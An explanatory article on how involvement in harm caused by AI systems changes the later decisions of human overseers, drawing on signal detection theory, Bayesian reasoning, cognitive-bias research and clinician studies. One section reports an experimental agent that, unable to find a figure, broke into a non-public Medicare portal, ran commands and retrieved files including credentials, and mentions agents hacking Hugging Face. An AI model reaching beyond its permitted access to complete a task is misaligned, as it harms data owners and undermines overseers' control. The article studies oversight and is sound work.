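# How involvement in AI-caused harm affects the later judgment of human overseers

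## Who oversees AI systems, and how can they be involved in a harm?

Human overseers of artificial intelligence (AI) approve, monitor, review, moderate or test what a system does, and step in when it goes wrong. Some of these jobs exist because the law requires them, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Oversight does not catch everything, so some overseers will approve, miss or fail to stop something that hurts someone. Many will then return to the same work, and their later decisions may differ from their earlier ones. Researchers have long studied this sequence in medicine, but hardly at all in AI. It matters for safety as much as for staff welfare, because an overseer whose judgment has shifted is still responsible for preventing harm in later cases.

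### What each overseer sees and can stop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. Overseers monitor AI systems and intervene in them. To intervene, they need enough understanding to recognise when action is needed and enough control to take it.

The same paper divides oversight into layers. Real-time overseers halt or correct a single output before it does damage. Systemic overseers watch many cases over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. In one of the paper's examples, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist reads the scan along with the tool's mark, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy. If the tool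 misses a bleed and the patient dies, all three have some connection to the death, though the radiologist had the scan on the screen and the safety officer may have had only a monthly error rate that looked normal.

Five jobs account for most human oversight of AI systems. An agent, in the second row, is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on its own.

| Overseer | What the person sees | What the person can stop |
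|---|---|---|
| Clinician who receives AI advice | The patient or the record, and the tool's suggestion | One diagnosis or treatment, before it reaches the patient |
| Engineer who approves an agent's actions | A proposed command, often with the agent's own explanation of it | That command, before it runs |
| Monitor of live systems | Logs, alerts and samples from many runs | A run or a whole service, usually after it has started |
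| Content moderator | Posts, images or conversations that a filter or a user has flagged | The further spread of an item, seldom its first viewing |
| Red-teamer, who tests a system by acting as someone who wants it to do harm | Harmful outputs that the tester has provoked on purpose | Nothing directly; the tester reports flaws to the people who decide on release |

One organisation may need several of these people at once. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency, recommends safeguards for using AI agents, including human approval for high-impact actions, continuous monitoring of the agents, and regular red-teaming.

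### Ways of being involved

An overseer is most plainly involved in a harm when they approve the action that causes it, as when a clinician accepts a wrong dose or an engineer lets an agent run a command that deletes patient records. The harm then follows from a decision that can be traced to a specific person. Involvement is harder to establish when the overseer misses a case that was on the screen or in the logs, either because they thought it was harmless or because they never looked at it.

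Other overseers see the problem but do not act. They may doubt their own reading, lack the authority to stop the system, or want more facts first. Testers are less directly involved. A red-teamer who examined the system months earlier may have missed the flaw, or may have reported it and seen the system released anyway, and people in these two positions are likely to think about the harm very differently. Other people are witnesses, such as a colleague on the same shift or a moderator who reads a conversation after the user has come to harm.

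How much of the harm a person could have prevented varies across these positions, and a set of four conditions helps to say how. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, take the conditions from earlier work by Sterz and others, who hold that an overseer is effective only if all four are present:

- causal power, the means to intervene
- epistemic access, enough knowledge to recognise the risk
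- self-control, which a tired or drunk overseer lacks
- fitting intentions, the motivation to do the job properly

An overseer without the first two could not have stopped the harm, whatever their job title. Gaube and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

Such a person may still feel responsible. In medicine, PSNet's *Second Victims* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that the severity of the error, the outcome for the patient and the clinician's perceived responsibility all seem to predict how distressed the clinician becomes. Perceived responsibility can differ from the share an investigator would assign. An engineer who clicked "approve" on a command nobody could have understood in the time available might well feel guiltier than the manager who set the time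 limit.

### The Medicare portal breach of June 2026

In June 2026 an agent built by OpenAI broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and the public record of who knew what is unusually detailed. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduces much of the company's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it found a way into the non-public side of the portal, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files, still looking for the figure. OpenAI has found no evidence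 that the model reached anyone's medical records.

The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline that draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

- **19 June**, between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia: the agent enters the portal.
- **12 August**: by this date OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs.
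- **10 September**: the team emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Nobody at the agency notices the email that day.
- **11 September**: agency staff find it in a daily sweep, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September**: they confirm that the weakness is real.

OpenAI had begun the review because of a different incident, in which its agents hacked into Hugging Face, a US technology firm (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

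Nobody is known to have approved the intrusion, and OpenAI says it did not authorise it. The clearest human involvement was by the people who knew by 12 August and did not tell the agency for another four weeks. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts better before contacting those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, reports that Kwon also said staff saw a "technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Both explanations are an executive's account of other people's reasoning, given under political pressure. The email was still incomplete after the wait. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials,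 but the company's statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

Security staff on the Australian side did not catch the intrusion themselves. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's message. The staff were defending a website and had no part in overseeing the model, so they do not count as overseers, though they may feel as bad about missing the intrusion as an overseer would.

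It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI was watching the run in June. It is also unclear how the staff concerned reacted, whether they now decide differently, and whether any of them has left, which are the questions that matter most here. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), Kwon told the inquiry that extra monitoring now lets staff step in at once and stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. This change is sensible, but it also means that the next time a model gets out, there may be a particular person on duty who could have stopped it.

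### Involvement and distressing exposure

Overseers can suffer from their work without having had any part in a harm. A moderator who spends a shift looking at images of abuse, and correctly removes them all, has had distressing exposure, meaning contact with disturbing material at work. So has a red-teamer who spends a week coaxing a model into writing threats. Neither has let anything harmful through. The engineer who approved the deletion of patient records shares responsibility for a serious harm but had no distressing exposure, because the screen showed only code.

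Involvement in a harm and exposure to it often occur together. A clinician who followed bad advice may also have seen the patient die, and a moderator who left up a video may later have to watch it again for the investigation. Most research on moderators measures exposure, and often does not record whether the worker's own decision preceded an injury. High rates of distress in that research are therefore weak evidence of guilt or second thoughts, and no direct evidence of how people judge the next case after a mistake. Blurring images or shortening shifts reduces exposure, but does not address whether they should have seen the problem, which people involved in a harm keep asking themselves.

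### The term "second victim"

In 2000, Albert Wu coined the term "second victim" for a clinician in this position, with the patient as the first victim. Susan Scott and colleagues later defined a second victim, in a passage quoted by PSNet, as a provider who is involved in an unanticipated adverse event, a medical error or a patient injury and is "traumatized by the event". An adverse event is harm to a patient that arises from care, with or without an error.

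In 2022 an international group of experts agreed on a wider definition. *H-SVEST* (Cohen, Sela and colleagues, 2024) quotes it as covering any health care worker "directly or indirectly involved" who "becomes victimized in the sense that also the worker is negatively impacted". The worker no longer has to be traumatised, and involvement may be indirect. The definition covers only health workers, but by analogy it would include red-teamers and safety officers as well as clinicians at the bedside.

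By definition, a second victim is a worker who was badly affected by the event, so clinicians who come through the same event unshaken do not count. A study that recruits only second victims therefore cannot show how often involvement does damage. Cohen and colleagues surveyed 172 Israeli nurses to validate a questionnaire, and all of them reported having had the experience. The sample was suitable for testing the questionnaire but not for estimating a rate. The researchers also cite prevalence figures from 40 to 90 per cent, and attribute the spread to how aware providers are of the phenomenon.

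There is also a moral objection to the phrase "second victim". Melissa Clarkson, a biomedical informatics researcher at the University of Kentucky, argued in a medical journal that health care should drop it. Clarkson accepts that clinicians can suffer greatly after a harm and deserve help, but objects to the word "victim". People expect clinicians to keep patients safe, but they don't expect victims to fix the situation that hurt them, so a clinician who learns to think as a victim may lose sight of the duty to protect patients. Patient advocates dislike the term too. Clarkson observes that hospitals seldom call the injured patient a "first victim", yet they train staff to see themselves as the second. The label may also discourage clinicians from seeking help, since physicians in particular tend to resent it and some may avoid support programmes that use it. Clarkson prefers plain wording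 such as "nurse involved with an error".

Defenders of the term reply that it is meant to draw attention to an injury that is easy to overlook, and that clinicians can use it and still take patient safety seriously. The 2022 group kept the word. Both sides accept that the distress is real. They disagree about how the name affects accountability and people's willingness to seek help, and the case on both points rests more on argument and anecdote than on measurement. The plain wording suits AI overseers better because it describes what happened without assuming how the person reacted, and it reserves "victim" for the people the system hurt.

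Some writers also call the hospital the third victim, and Cohen and colleagues mention a fourth, the next patient the affected professional treats. The risk to that patient is the reason to study overseers' decisions as well as their feelings.

### Four possible changes, and the direct evidence for them

Four changes could affect that next person. Defensive practice means making decisions more to avoid blame than to serve the person affected. An overseer might block every borderline request, or pass it to a superior so that someone else is responsible. Burnout is exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of ineffectiveness caused by work. Loss of vigilance is a decline in attention while watching for rare signals over a long period, which is how monitors spend most of their day. Attrition is staff leaving a job or the profession, often taking experience with them.

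Cohen and colleagues cite studies that report three of the four among clinicians: burnout, defensive or poorer treatment, and leaving or thinking of leaving. They don't list reduced vigilance, but PSNet's summary of interviews with 31 clinicians gives some reason to expect it. The summary describes clinicians who were distracted right after the event and needed others to take over, and who later replayed it repeatedly in "haunted re-enactments". Someone replaying a past case has less attention for the log they are reviewing.

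Sterz's four conditions help show why these changes matter. Two of them, causal power and epistemic access, come largely with the post, so an overseer has much the same controls and dashboards after a harm as before it. The other two, self-control and fitting intentions, depend on the person. Exhaustion and wandering attention weaken self-control, and fear of blame can distort intentions. An organisation's oversight could therefore be weaker after a harm even if every formal element of it stays in place.

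The change can be for the better. Some clinicians in the same interviews brought something good out of the event. An overseer who had been approving too many cases may also be right to grow stricter, so it matters whether a harm changes the overseer's threshold (how much suspicion they need before stopping a case) or their sensitivity (how well they can tell harmful cases from harmless ones).

No known study has followed AI overseers after a real harm and measured any of the four. Faas and colleagues' workshops come closer than most work to the daily experience of the job. Groups of three experts in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each. Many checked every answer one by one and found that ineffective and frustrating. The workshops show that oversight can be tedious and discouraging even when nothing has gone wrong.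 They involved no real harm, and no participants returned later to repeat the task after making a mistake.

The evidence therefore has to come from people who share part of the overseer's situation. Clinicians after adverse events are the closest match on responsibility, since their own decisions can precede an injury. But they usually know the patient, while an engineer approving commands may never learn the name of anyone affected. Moderators and red-teamers do work that is closer to AI, but studies of them mostly concern exposure to harmful content. Officials whom the public has blamed for a death show how scrutiny affects later decisions. Experiments in which people watch an AI system fail involve the right kind of system, but the harm is usually a lost point or a few cents.

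## How much should one harm change an overseer's decisions?

Suppose an engineer approves an agent's command, the command deletes patient records, and the next week the engineer blocks twice as many commands as before. The engineer may have learned from the harm or overreacted to it, and the number of blocked commands isn't enough to tell which. Judging the change fairly requires a standard for how suspicious the engineer should be before blocking a command, and for how far one more harm should move that threshold. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, provides a way to set the threshold, and Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of new evidence, provides a way to work out how far it should move.

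### Threshold and sensitivity

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a person on a foggy street who hears something like footsteps, sees a vague outline and has to decide whether anyone is coming. The theory assumes that the person combines all the clues into a single number, the strength of the evidence. The number tends to be higher when somebody is there, but it varies between occasions, so it can sometimes be low even when somebody is there or high when nobody is.

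Gaube and colleagues describe the monitoring of AI in the same way, as a search for cues that a system is behaving badly. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. For an overseer, the single number is a level of suspicion, and the model works like this:

1. Harmless cases arouse varying amounts of suspicion, which follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
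2. Harmful cases follow a bell curve of the same width with a higher average, d′ (pronounced "d prime"). This distance between the two averages is the overseer's sensitivity. At a d′ of 0 the overseer is guessing. At a d′ of 2 the average harmful case looks more suspicious than about 98 per cent of harmless ones.
3. The overseer stops every case that arouses more suspicion than the threshold, x.
4. A harmful case below x gets through, which is a miss. A harmless case above x gets stopped, which is a false alarm.

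The curves overlap, so no threshold removes both kinds of error. Lowering the threshold x reduces misses but increases false alarms, and only a larger d′ can reduce both. Gaube and colleagues list poorly designed interfaces, too little time, and lapses of attention or motivation among the things that make cues harder to detect. Replaying an earlier case could distract an overseer and so lower d′, whether or not the threshold changes.

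A plain accuracy score does not reveal which of the two has changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows this with AI overseers. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error, and they could always see the customer review that exposed it. Only the labels on the reviews and the amount of detail each recommendation gave about its own checking varied. Together, the models caught at least 99 per cent of the errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts of checking grew more elaborate, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58 to 96 per cent. Two of the five models hardly changed. These results are weak evidence about human psychology, but they show that an overseer can keep catching nearly every error while becoming much less useful.

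### The best threshold

Stopping a case risks a false alarm, and letting it through risks a miss. An overseer who wants to keep the total cost down should stop a case when

probability that it is harmful × cost of a miss > probability that it is harmless × cost of a false alarm.

Both probabilities depend partly on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful, and partly on the evidence in the case itself. The likelihood ratio measures that evidence. It is the number of times more likely a harmful case is than a harmless one to arouse exactly this much suspicion. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the odds of harm before anyone has looked at the case. After some rearranging, the overseer should stop a case when

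likelihood ratio > [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a suspicion level of y is e raised to the power (d′y − d′²/2). Setting this equal to the right-hand side above, taking natural logarithms and solving for y gives the best threshold:

x = ln(right-hand side) / d′ + d′/2.

The base rate and the consequences of errors often justify moving the decision threshold in opposite directions. Landy's example is airport baggage screening, where bombs are so rare that screeners have reason to set a high threshold for flagging a bag, but so deadly that they have reason to set a low one.

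Suppose an overseer with a d′ of 2 reviews 10,000 cases, of which 1 per cent are harmful, and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The odds against harm are 99 to 1 and a false alarm is 1/99 as bad as a miss, so the right-hand side is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best threshold is 1.0. The table compares this overseer with four others. It gives the weight of errors in units of one false alarm and rounds only at the end.

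| Overseer | d′ | x | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 2.0 | 1.0 | 16 | 1,571 | 3,141 |
| Too cautious | 2.0 | 0.5 | 7 | 3,055 | 3,716 |
| Too lax | 2.0 | 1.5 | 31 | 661 | 3,716 |
| Less sensitive | 1.5 | 1.0 | 31 | 1,571 | 4,625 |
| Less sensitive, with the best threshold for that d′ | 1.5 | 0.75 | 23 | 2,244 | 4,487 |

Losing half a unit of sensitivity (d′) adds about 1,484 to the cost, more than two and a half times as much as lowering the threshold by half a unit. Adjusting the threshold after sensitivity falls removes less than a tenth of the added cost. Excessive caution can add as much to the cost as this loss of sensitivity, but only when it is extreme. With a d′ of 2, the threshold would have to fall to about 0.17, where the overseer stops 43 per cent of harmless cases. An organisation that sees an overseer blocking more cases after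 a harm should therefore first check whether the overseer can still tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

The figure of 99 is a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and a harm can reasonably change it. After meeting an injured patient's family, an overseer may conclude that they had been taking misses too lightly. A threshold of 0.5, which looks too cautious in the table, is right for an overseer who thinks a miss is about 269 times as bad as a false alarm. If each overseer sets this ratio privately, two equally skilled people will treat the same request differently, so it is better for the organisation to set the ratio and write it down.

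Landy reports that when experimenters change the base rate or the payoffs, observers usually move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. They do especially badly when one kind of case is much rarer than the other, as in most oversight. An overseer who becomes stricter after a harm could therefore be moving from a threshold that was too high towards the best one. To know whether this is so, someone has to work out how strong the harm was as evidence.

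### What one harm can teach

How much a harm should shift the estimated base rate depends on how many cases the overseer has already seen. If a system has caused 100 harms in 10,000 cases and the next case is also harmful, the estimate rises from 1 per cent to 101 in 10,001, or 1.01 per cent. The best threshold then moves from 1.0 to 0.995, a change too small to notice. An overseer of this system who becomes visibly stricter after one ordinary harm has overreacted, unless the harm revealed something beyond the fact that it happened.

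A new system is different because a single harm can justify a substantial change in the threshold. Suppose the overseer expects a base rate of about 1 per cent, but only as firmly as if they had seen 1 harmful case and 99 harmless ones. Statisticians write this belief as Beta(1, 99). If the next case does harm, the counts become 2 and 99, and the estimate nearly doubles to 2 in 101, or about 2 per cent. The best threshold then falls to about 0.65.

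This precaution also adds little loss if the true rate turns out to be 1 per cent after all. An overseer who works at 0.65 would then incur a loss of about 3,423 per 10,000 cases, which is 9 per cent more than the minimum.

The same arithmetic limits how long the extra caution should last. If the next 99 cases are harmless, the estimate returns to 1 per cent and the best threshold to 1.0. After 1,000 harmless cases, the estimate is below 0.2 per cent and the best threshold is about 1.86. An overseer who still uses a threshold of 0.65 by then is not following the evidence, assuming they learned that those cases were harmless.

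These calculations treat cases as independent. With AI systems they often aren't, because thousands of organisations may run copies of one model, and every copy has the same faults. One failure can then be evidence about all of them. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault, which would make 20 per cent of cases harmful instead of 1 per cent. When a case does harm, the probability of the fault rises to about 29 per cent, and the expected share of harmful cases rises from 1.4 to 6.5 per cent. With the same d′ and costs as before, the best threshold drops almost to zero, and the overseer would stop nearly half of all harmless cases. It may be better to withdraw the model until someone finds the fault.

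Looking for related failures is a sensible response too, and it is how OpenAI found the Medicare breach.

Overseers who were not on duty have the same reason to respond to a shared fault as the one who was. A practical test of whether a change reflects learning is therefore whether a competent colleague who knows all the facts, but had no part in the harm, would make the same change. If only the engineer who clicked "approve" becomes stricter, either the engineer has overreacted or the colleagues have learned too little. The exception is when the engineer knows something the colleagues don't, such as that a long queue led the engineer to skim the command.

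The most valuable lesson from a harm is often a new cue, because it can reduce both misses and false alarms, whereas changing the threshold alone reduces one by increasing the other. If an investigation finds a warning sign that overseers had been ignoring, and learning to spot it raises d′ from 2 to 2.5, the best threshold rises to 1.25. Misses then fall from 16 to about 11, false alarms fall from 1,571 to about 1,046, and the total loss from these errors falls by a third.

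Finding the right lesson in a single event is hard, however. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations use rare events to interpret their history, and points out that they have to balance agreeing on an interpretation against getting it right. For example, a team might quickly agree that the engineer was careless and leave the faulty model running.

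### How people misread a bad outcome

Even the best overseer in the table misses 16 harmful cases, about 1 in every 526 cases let through, while following the rule that keeps total costs lowest. A miss is therefore weak evidence that the threshold was wrong. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by a result that the decision-maker could not have known, makes this hard to accept.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he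 died. Across seven pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, ratings were 0.70 points higher after a success. In a little under half of the comparisons, the student rated both versions equally.

The sample was tiny, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) found the same result in a preregistered replication with 692 people recruited online. Unlike the original experiment, the replication did not have each participant rate both versions of a case.

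Taking the outcome into account is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, when the person judging has no better information. It can also improve estimates for similar decisions in future, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck helps show how many are red. Neither reason applied to the students, because they had all the relevant information that the physician had. The students whom the researchers asked still took outcomes into account, even though they agreed that outcomes should not count.

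The students were judging strangers, but an overseer after a harm is judging their own decision. Baron and Hershey note that people can judge their own past decisions, though the heart-surgery experiment did not test this. Overseers may also struggle to reconstruct what they knew at the time. In research on hindsight bias that Baron and Hershey discuss, Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know how something turned out overestimate how likely it would have seemed beforehand. An engineer may come to believe that a command was obviously dangerous and that only a lower threshold will prevent a repeat, when the command had looked like hundreds of harmless ones.

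Memory can distort the estimated base rate as well. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called the availability heuristic. In one study, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 of them chose first place for most of the letters.

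Judging how common something is by how easily it comes to mind often works, because frequent things are usually easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. Tversky and Kahneman observe that many people temporarily feel an accident is more likely after they see an overturned car by the road, though the car adds almost nothing to what they know about accident rates. A harm that an overseer was involved in is likely to be more memorable than a stranger's car, and it may make harm feel far more common than the 1.01 per cent base rate that a long record supports.

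Another of their examples points to a loss of sensitivity. A clinician judging whether a patient is at risk of suicide may compare the patient with past patients who attempted it. If the new patient resembles them, the risk seems high, even though most depressed patients never attempt suicide. If not, the clinician may feel reassured without good reason. Similarly, an overseer whose one vivid memory is of deleted records might stop every command that contains the word "delete" and pay less attention to a command that quietly copies the records somewhere else. This overseer would have more false alarms on one kind of case and more misses on another, which could lower d′ measured over all cases.

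*Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* defends the habit of dwelling on extreme events. It presents a model in which people have time to imagine only a few of the possible consequences of a choice. They do best by giving extra weight to the most important ones, even if others are more probable. This is a good argument for thinking about disasters when deciding what to check, but not for believing that disasters are common. In the model, inflated estimates of their frequency are a side effect.

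### Switching and avoiding

After a bad result, many people do something else next time. Repeating whatever worked and switching whenever it fails is called "win-stay, lose-shift". Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, analysed an early version in which a player has two coins with unknown biases and earns a dollar for every head. The player keeps the same coin after a head and changes coins after a tail.

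The rule is better than ignoring results. Over the long run, a player who follows it loses at most about 17 cents a toss compared with always using the better coin. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can expect to lose up to 50 cents a toss. But the rule uses only the latest toss. Robbins showed that a player can reduce the long-run loss per toss to zero by choosing the coin with the better average so far, while still testing each coin now and then.

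Suppose an overseer can choose between two review procedures, one that lets harm through in 1 per cent of cases and one that does so in 2 per cent. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the overseer switches procedures after every failure, including failures of the better one. The overseer will therefore use the worse procedure a third of the time, however many years of records are available.

The win-stay, lose-shift rule is useful in some situations. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, ran evolutionary simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray a partner although both gain from cooperating. Players who followed the rule did unexpectedly well, partly because it let them recover from occasional mistakes. In medicine, Li and Colby (2021), in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery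 room*, argue that the rule makes sense only if the next patient closely resembles the last, but two women who happen to give birth consecutively can't be expected to be that similar. Singh (2019), in *What Passed Is Past?*, compared obstetricians' switching after a bad outcome with the behaviour of a simulated rational learner and concluded that Bayesian learning alone could not explain it. In AI oversight, consecutive cases will sometimes be similar enough for the rule to make sense, because two similar requests to the same faulty model may have more in common than two consecutive patients.

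A person who switches can switch back, but someone who avoids an option altogether never finds out whether it was sound. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. People who overrate an option keep using it and discover their mistake, while people who underrate it stop using it and so don't learn that they were wrong.

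*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect can occur even when people try an option less often after bad results, without avoiding it completely. In one example, an option's results vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average of those two results is positive, but only once more if it is negative. A learner whose first average was +1 can expect a final average of 1/6, while one who began at −1 can expect −2/3, because fewer new results dilute the unlucky start. Across all learners, the mean final average is −0.141, and about 59 per cent end up below zero. This bias does not depend on emotion or arithmetic errors. Learners who apply Bayes' rule correctly are right on average, but most of them still finish with too low an estimate.

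Oversight creates nearly ideal conditions for the hot stove effect. A harm may eventually reveal that an overseer was wrong to allow an action, but an action that is wrongly blocked never happens, so nothing shows that it was safe. An overseer who starts blocking every database command from a particular agent after a harm will collect no evidence that most of those commands were sound, and that evidence is what should bring the threshold for blocking back up.

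Denrell and March found that people who adapt more slowly are less prone to this bias, but they also persist longer with options that really are bad. When a fault may be present in every copy of a model, an overseer can't safely wait before responding. Whether anyone examines the blocked cases matters more than how quickly the overseer reacts. If a colleague runs a sample of the blocked commands on a test copy of the database, the overseer can block the whole category today and still learn next week that nearly all of the commands were harmless.

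## What do clinicians do differently after a patient is harmed?

Bayes' rule shows how far an overseer's threshold should move after a harm. The best evidence on how far thresholds actually move comes from clinicians, because hospitals, pharmacies and insurers record nearly every decision a clinician makes. Researchers can find a patient who was harmed, identify the doctor in charge, and compare how that doctor treated other patients before and after the harm.

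Comparing doctors' decisions before and after a patient is harmed rules out stable traits, such as a cautious temperament, as the cause of a change. A new guideline or another event at about the same time could still explain it. Several research teams have therefore also checked a decision that the harm should not affect. If a doctor prescribes less of the drug that caused a bleed but just as much of an unrelated drug, the doctor has probably not become reluctant to prescribe in general.

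### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, are prone to strokes. Warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, prevents many of those strokes but can cause severe bleeding, so a doctor can harm a patient either by prescribing it or by not prescribing it. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) compared how doctors in Ontario, Canada, responded to each kind of harm.

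The study included 530 doctors who had a patient with a major bleed on warfarin and who treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in both the 90 days before the bleed and the 90 days after. It compared each doctor's last patient before the bleed with the first patient after it. Of the earlier patients, 48.5 per cent received warfarin, compared with 41.9 per cent of the later ones. After adjustment for the patients' risks of stroke and bleeding, the odds of a prescription were 21 per cent lower after the bleed (95 per cent confidence interval, 38 per cent lower to no change). The doctors prescribed ACE inhibitors, a class of heart and blood pressure drugs, about as often as before.

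The researchers then looked at 704 doctors whose patient had a stroke while not taking warfarin. These doctors prescribed warfarin to 36.9 per cent of patients before the stroke and 35.9 per cent after it. If they had learned equally from both kinds of harm, they would have prescribed it more often after the stroke.

The asymmetry is less certain than those figures suggest. Choudhry and colleagues calculated that they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent rise in the odds, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The asymmetry also weakens over time. Between 91 and 180 days after the event, the odds were 40 per cent lower after a bleed and only 5 per cent higher after a stroke, a difference in size that is unlikely to be due to chance. In the last three months of the year, they were 28 per cent lower after a bleed and 23 per cent higher after a stroke, and the confidence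 intervals are too wide to show which response was larger. Doctors may react to both harms but take longer to react to a stroke.

One explanation for the asymmetry is that doctors avoid the choice they would most regret, which the physician Alvan Feinstein called the "chagrin factor". They may regret an injury they caused more than one they failed to prevent. Yusuke Nakamura, a Japanese cancer researcher who cited the study in a submission to a government committee, gave a different explanation, that doctors attributed the stroke to the disease and did not feel responsible for it. Prescription records don't include doctors' reasons, so they can't show which explanation is right.

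Childbirth offers a partial test of how doctors respond to harm from inaction, because an obstetrician can regret not having operated. *Adverse perinatal events and subsequent cesarean rate* (1999) followed 12 obstetricians through 3,008 deliveries, in which six severe harms occurred. Three babies died during labour, and three suffered lasting nerve damage after a shoulder became stuck, which happens in vaginal births. Among the obstetricians involved, the caesarean rate rose from 21.0 per cent over each one's 50 deliveries before the event to 28.7 per cent over the 50 after it. The rate for matched colleagues without such an event stayed at about 19 per cent. The increase amounts to about 23 extra caesareans in 300 deliveries, so the result is fragile, but it suggests that harm from inaction can affect doctors' later decisions.

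The visibility of the connection between the decision and the harm may matter more. An obstetrician sees a baby's injury happen minutes after the chance to operate has gone, whereas a stroke may happen at home, months after a clinician decides not to prescribe, and the patient might have had it anyway.

If so, AI overseers will also respond unevenly. An engineer who approved the command that deleted patient records can immediately see how the approval led to the harm. A monitor who never opened the relevant log is more like the doctor whose untreated patient has a stroke, and may not change how they work, even though they may have more to learn.

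### How large are the changes?

In 2021, the health economist Manasvini Singh published the largest study of delivery decisions, covering 86,345 births that 231 physicians attended at two academic hospitals over 21 years. Singh found that after a complication such as haemorrhage, obstructed labour or fetal distress, physicians were more likely to use the other delivery method for the next patient, a mild form of win-stay, lose-shift.

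The size of the effect is easy to misread. AAAS's *If doctors use heuristics to guide delivery decisions*, a news release from the journal's publisher, gives it as 3.4 per cent for a switch to vaginal delivery and 3.6 per cent for a switch to caesarean. These are relative increases, not percentage points, and they are the highest estimates. The release from UMass Amherst, Singh's university, also gives the changes in percentage points, which vary with the statistical model:

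- After a complicated caesarean, the chance of a vaginal delivery for the next patient rose by 0.6 to 2.4 points.
- After a complicated vaginal delivery, the chance of a caesarean for the next patient rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

The two sets of figures agree. If 2.4 points is a 3.4 per cent increase, about 71 per cent of births were vaginal, and if 1.1 points is a 3.6 per cent increase, about 31 per cent were caesareans, which adds up to roughly 100 per cent. Among 1,000 women whose clinician's previous patient had a complicated vaginal birth, between 1 and 11 more would have a caesarean.

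Patient Safety Solutions' *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Delivery Room* (2021) repeats an estimate that the switching led to about 23 potentially inappropriate caesareans and 50 potentially inappropriate vaginal deliveries a year at each hospital. Both numbers look too high, because they seem to come from applying the largest effects, 1.1 and 2.4 per cent, to every birth, when only births that follow a complication could be affected. Each hospital averaged about 2,056 births a year, and those percentages of 2,056 are 23 and 49.

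Bapu Jena, a physician and health policy researcher at Harvard, also points out in Tradeoffs that the records can't prove the complication made the obstetrician switch, because they don't contain the original birth plan. Jena still finds the analysis "pretty convincing". Li and Colby report that the effect held up across 2,560 versions of the statistical model and was stronger when the earlier complications were more numerous or more severe.

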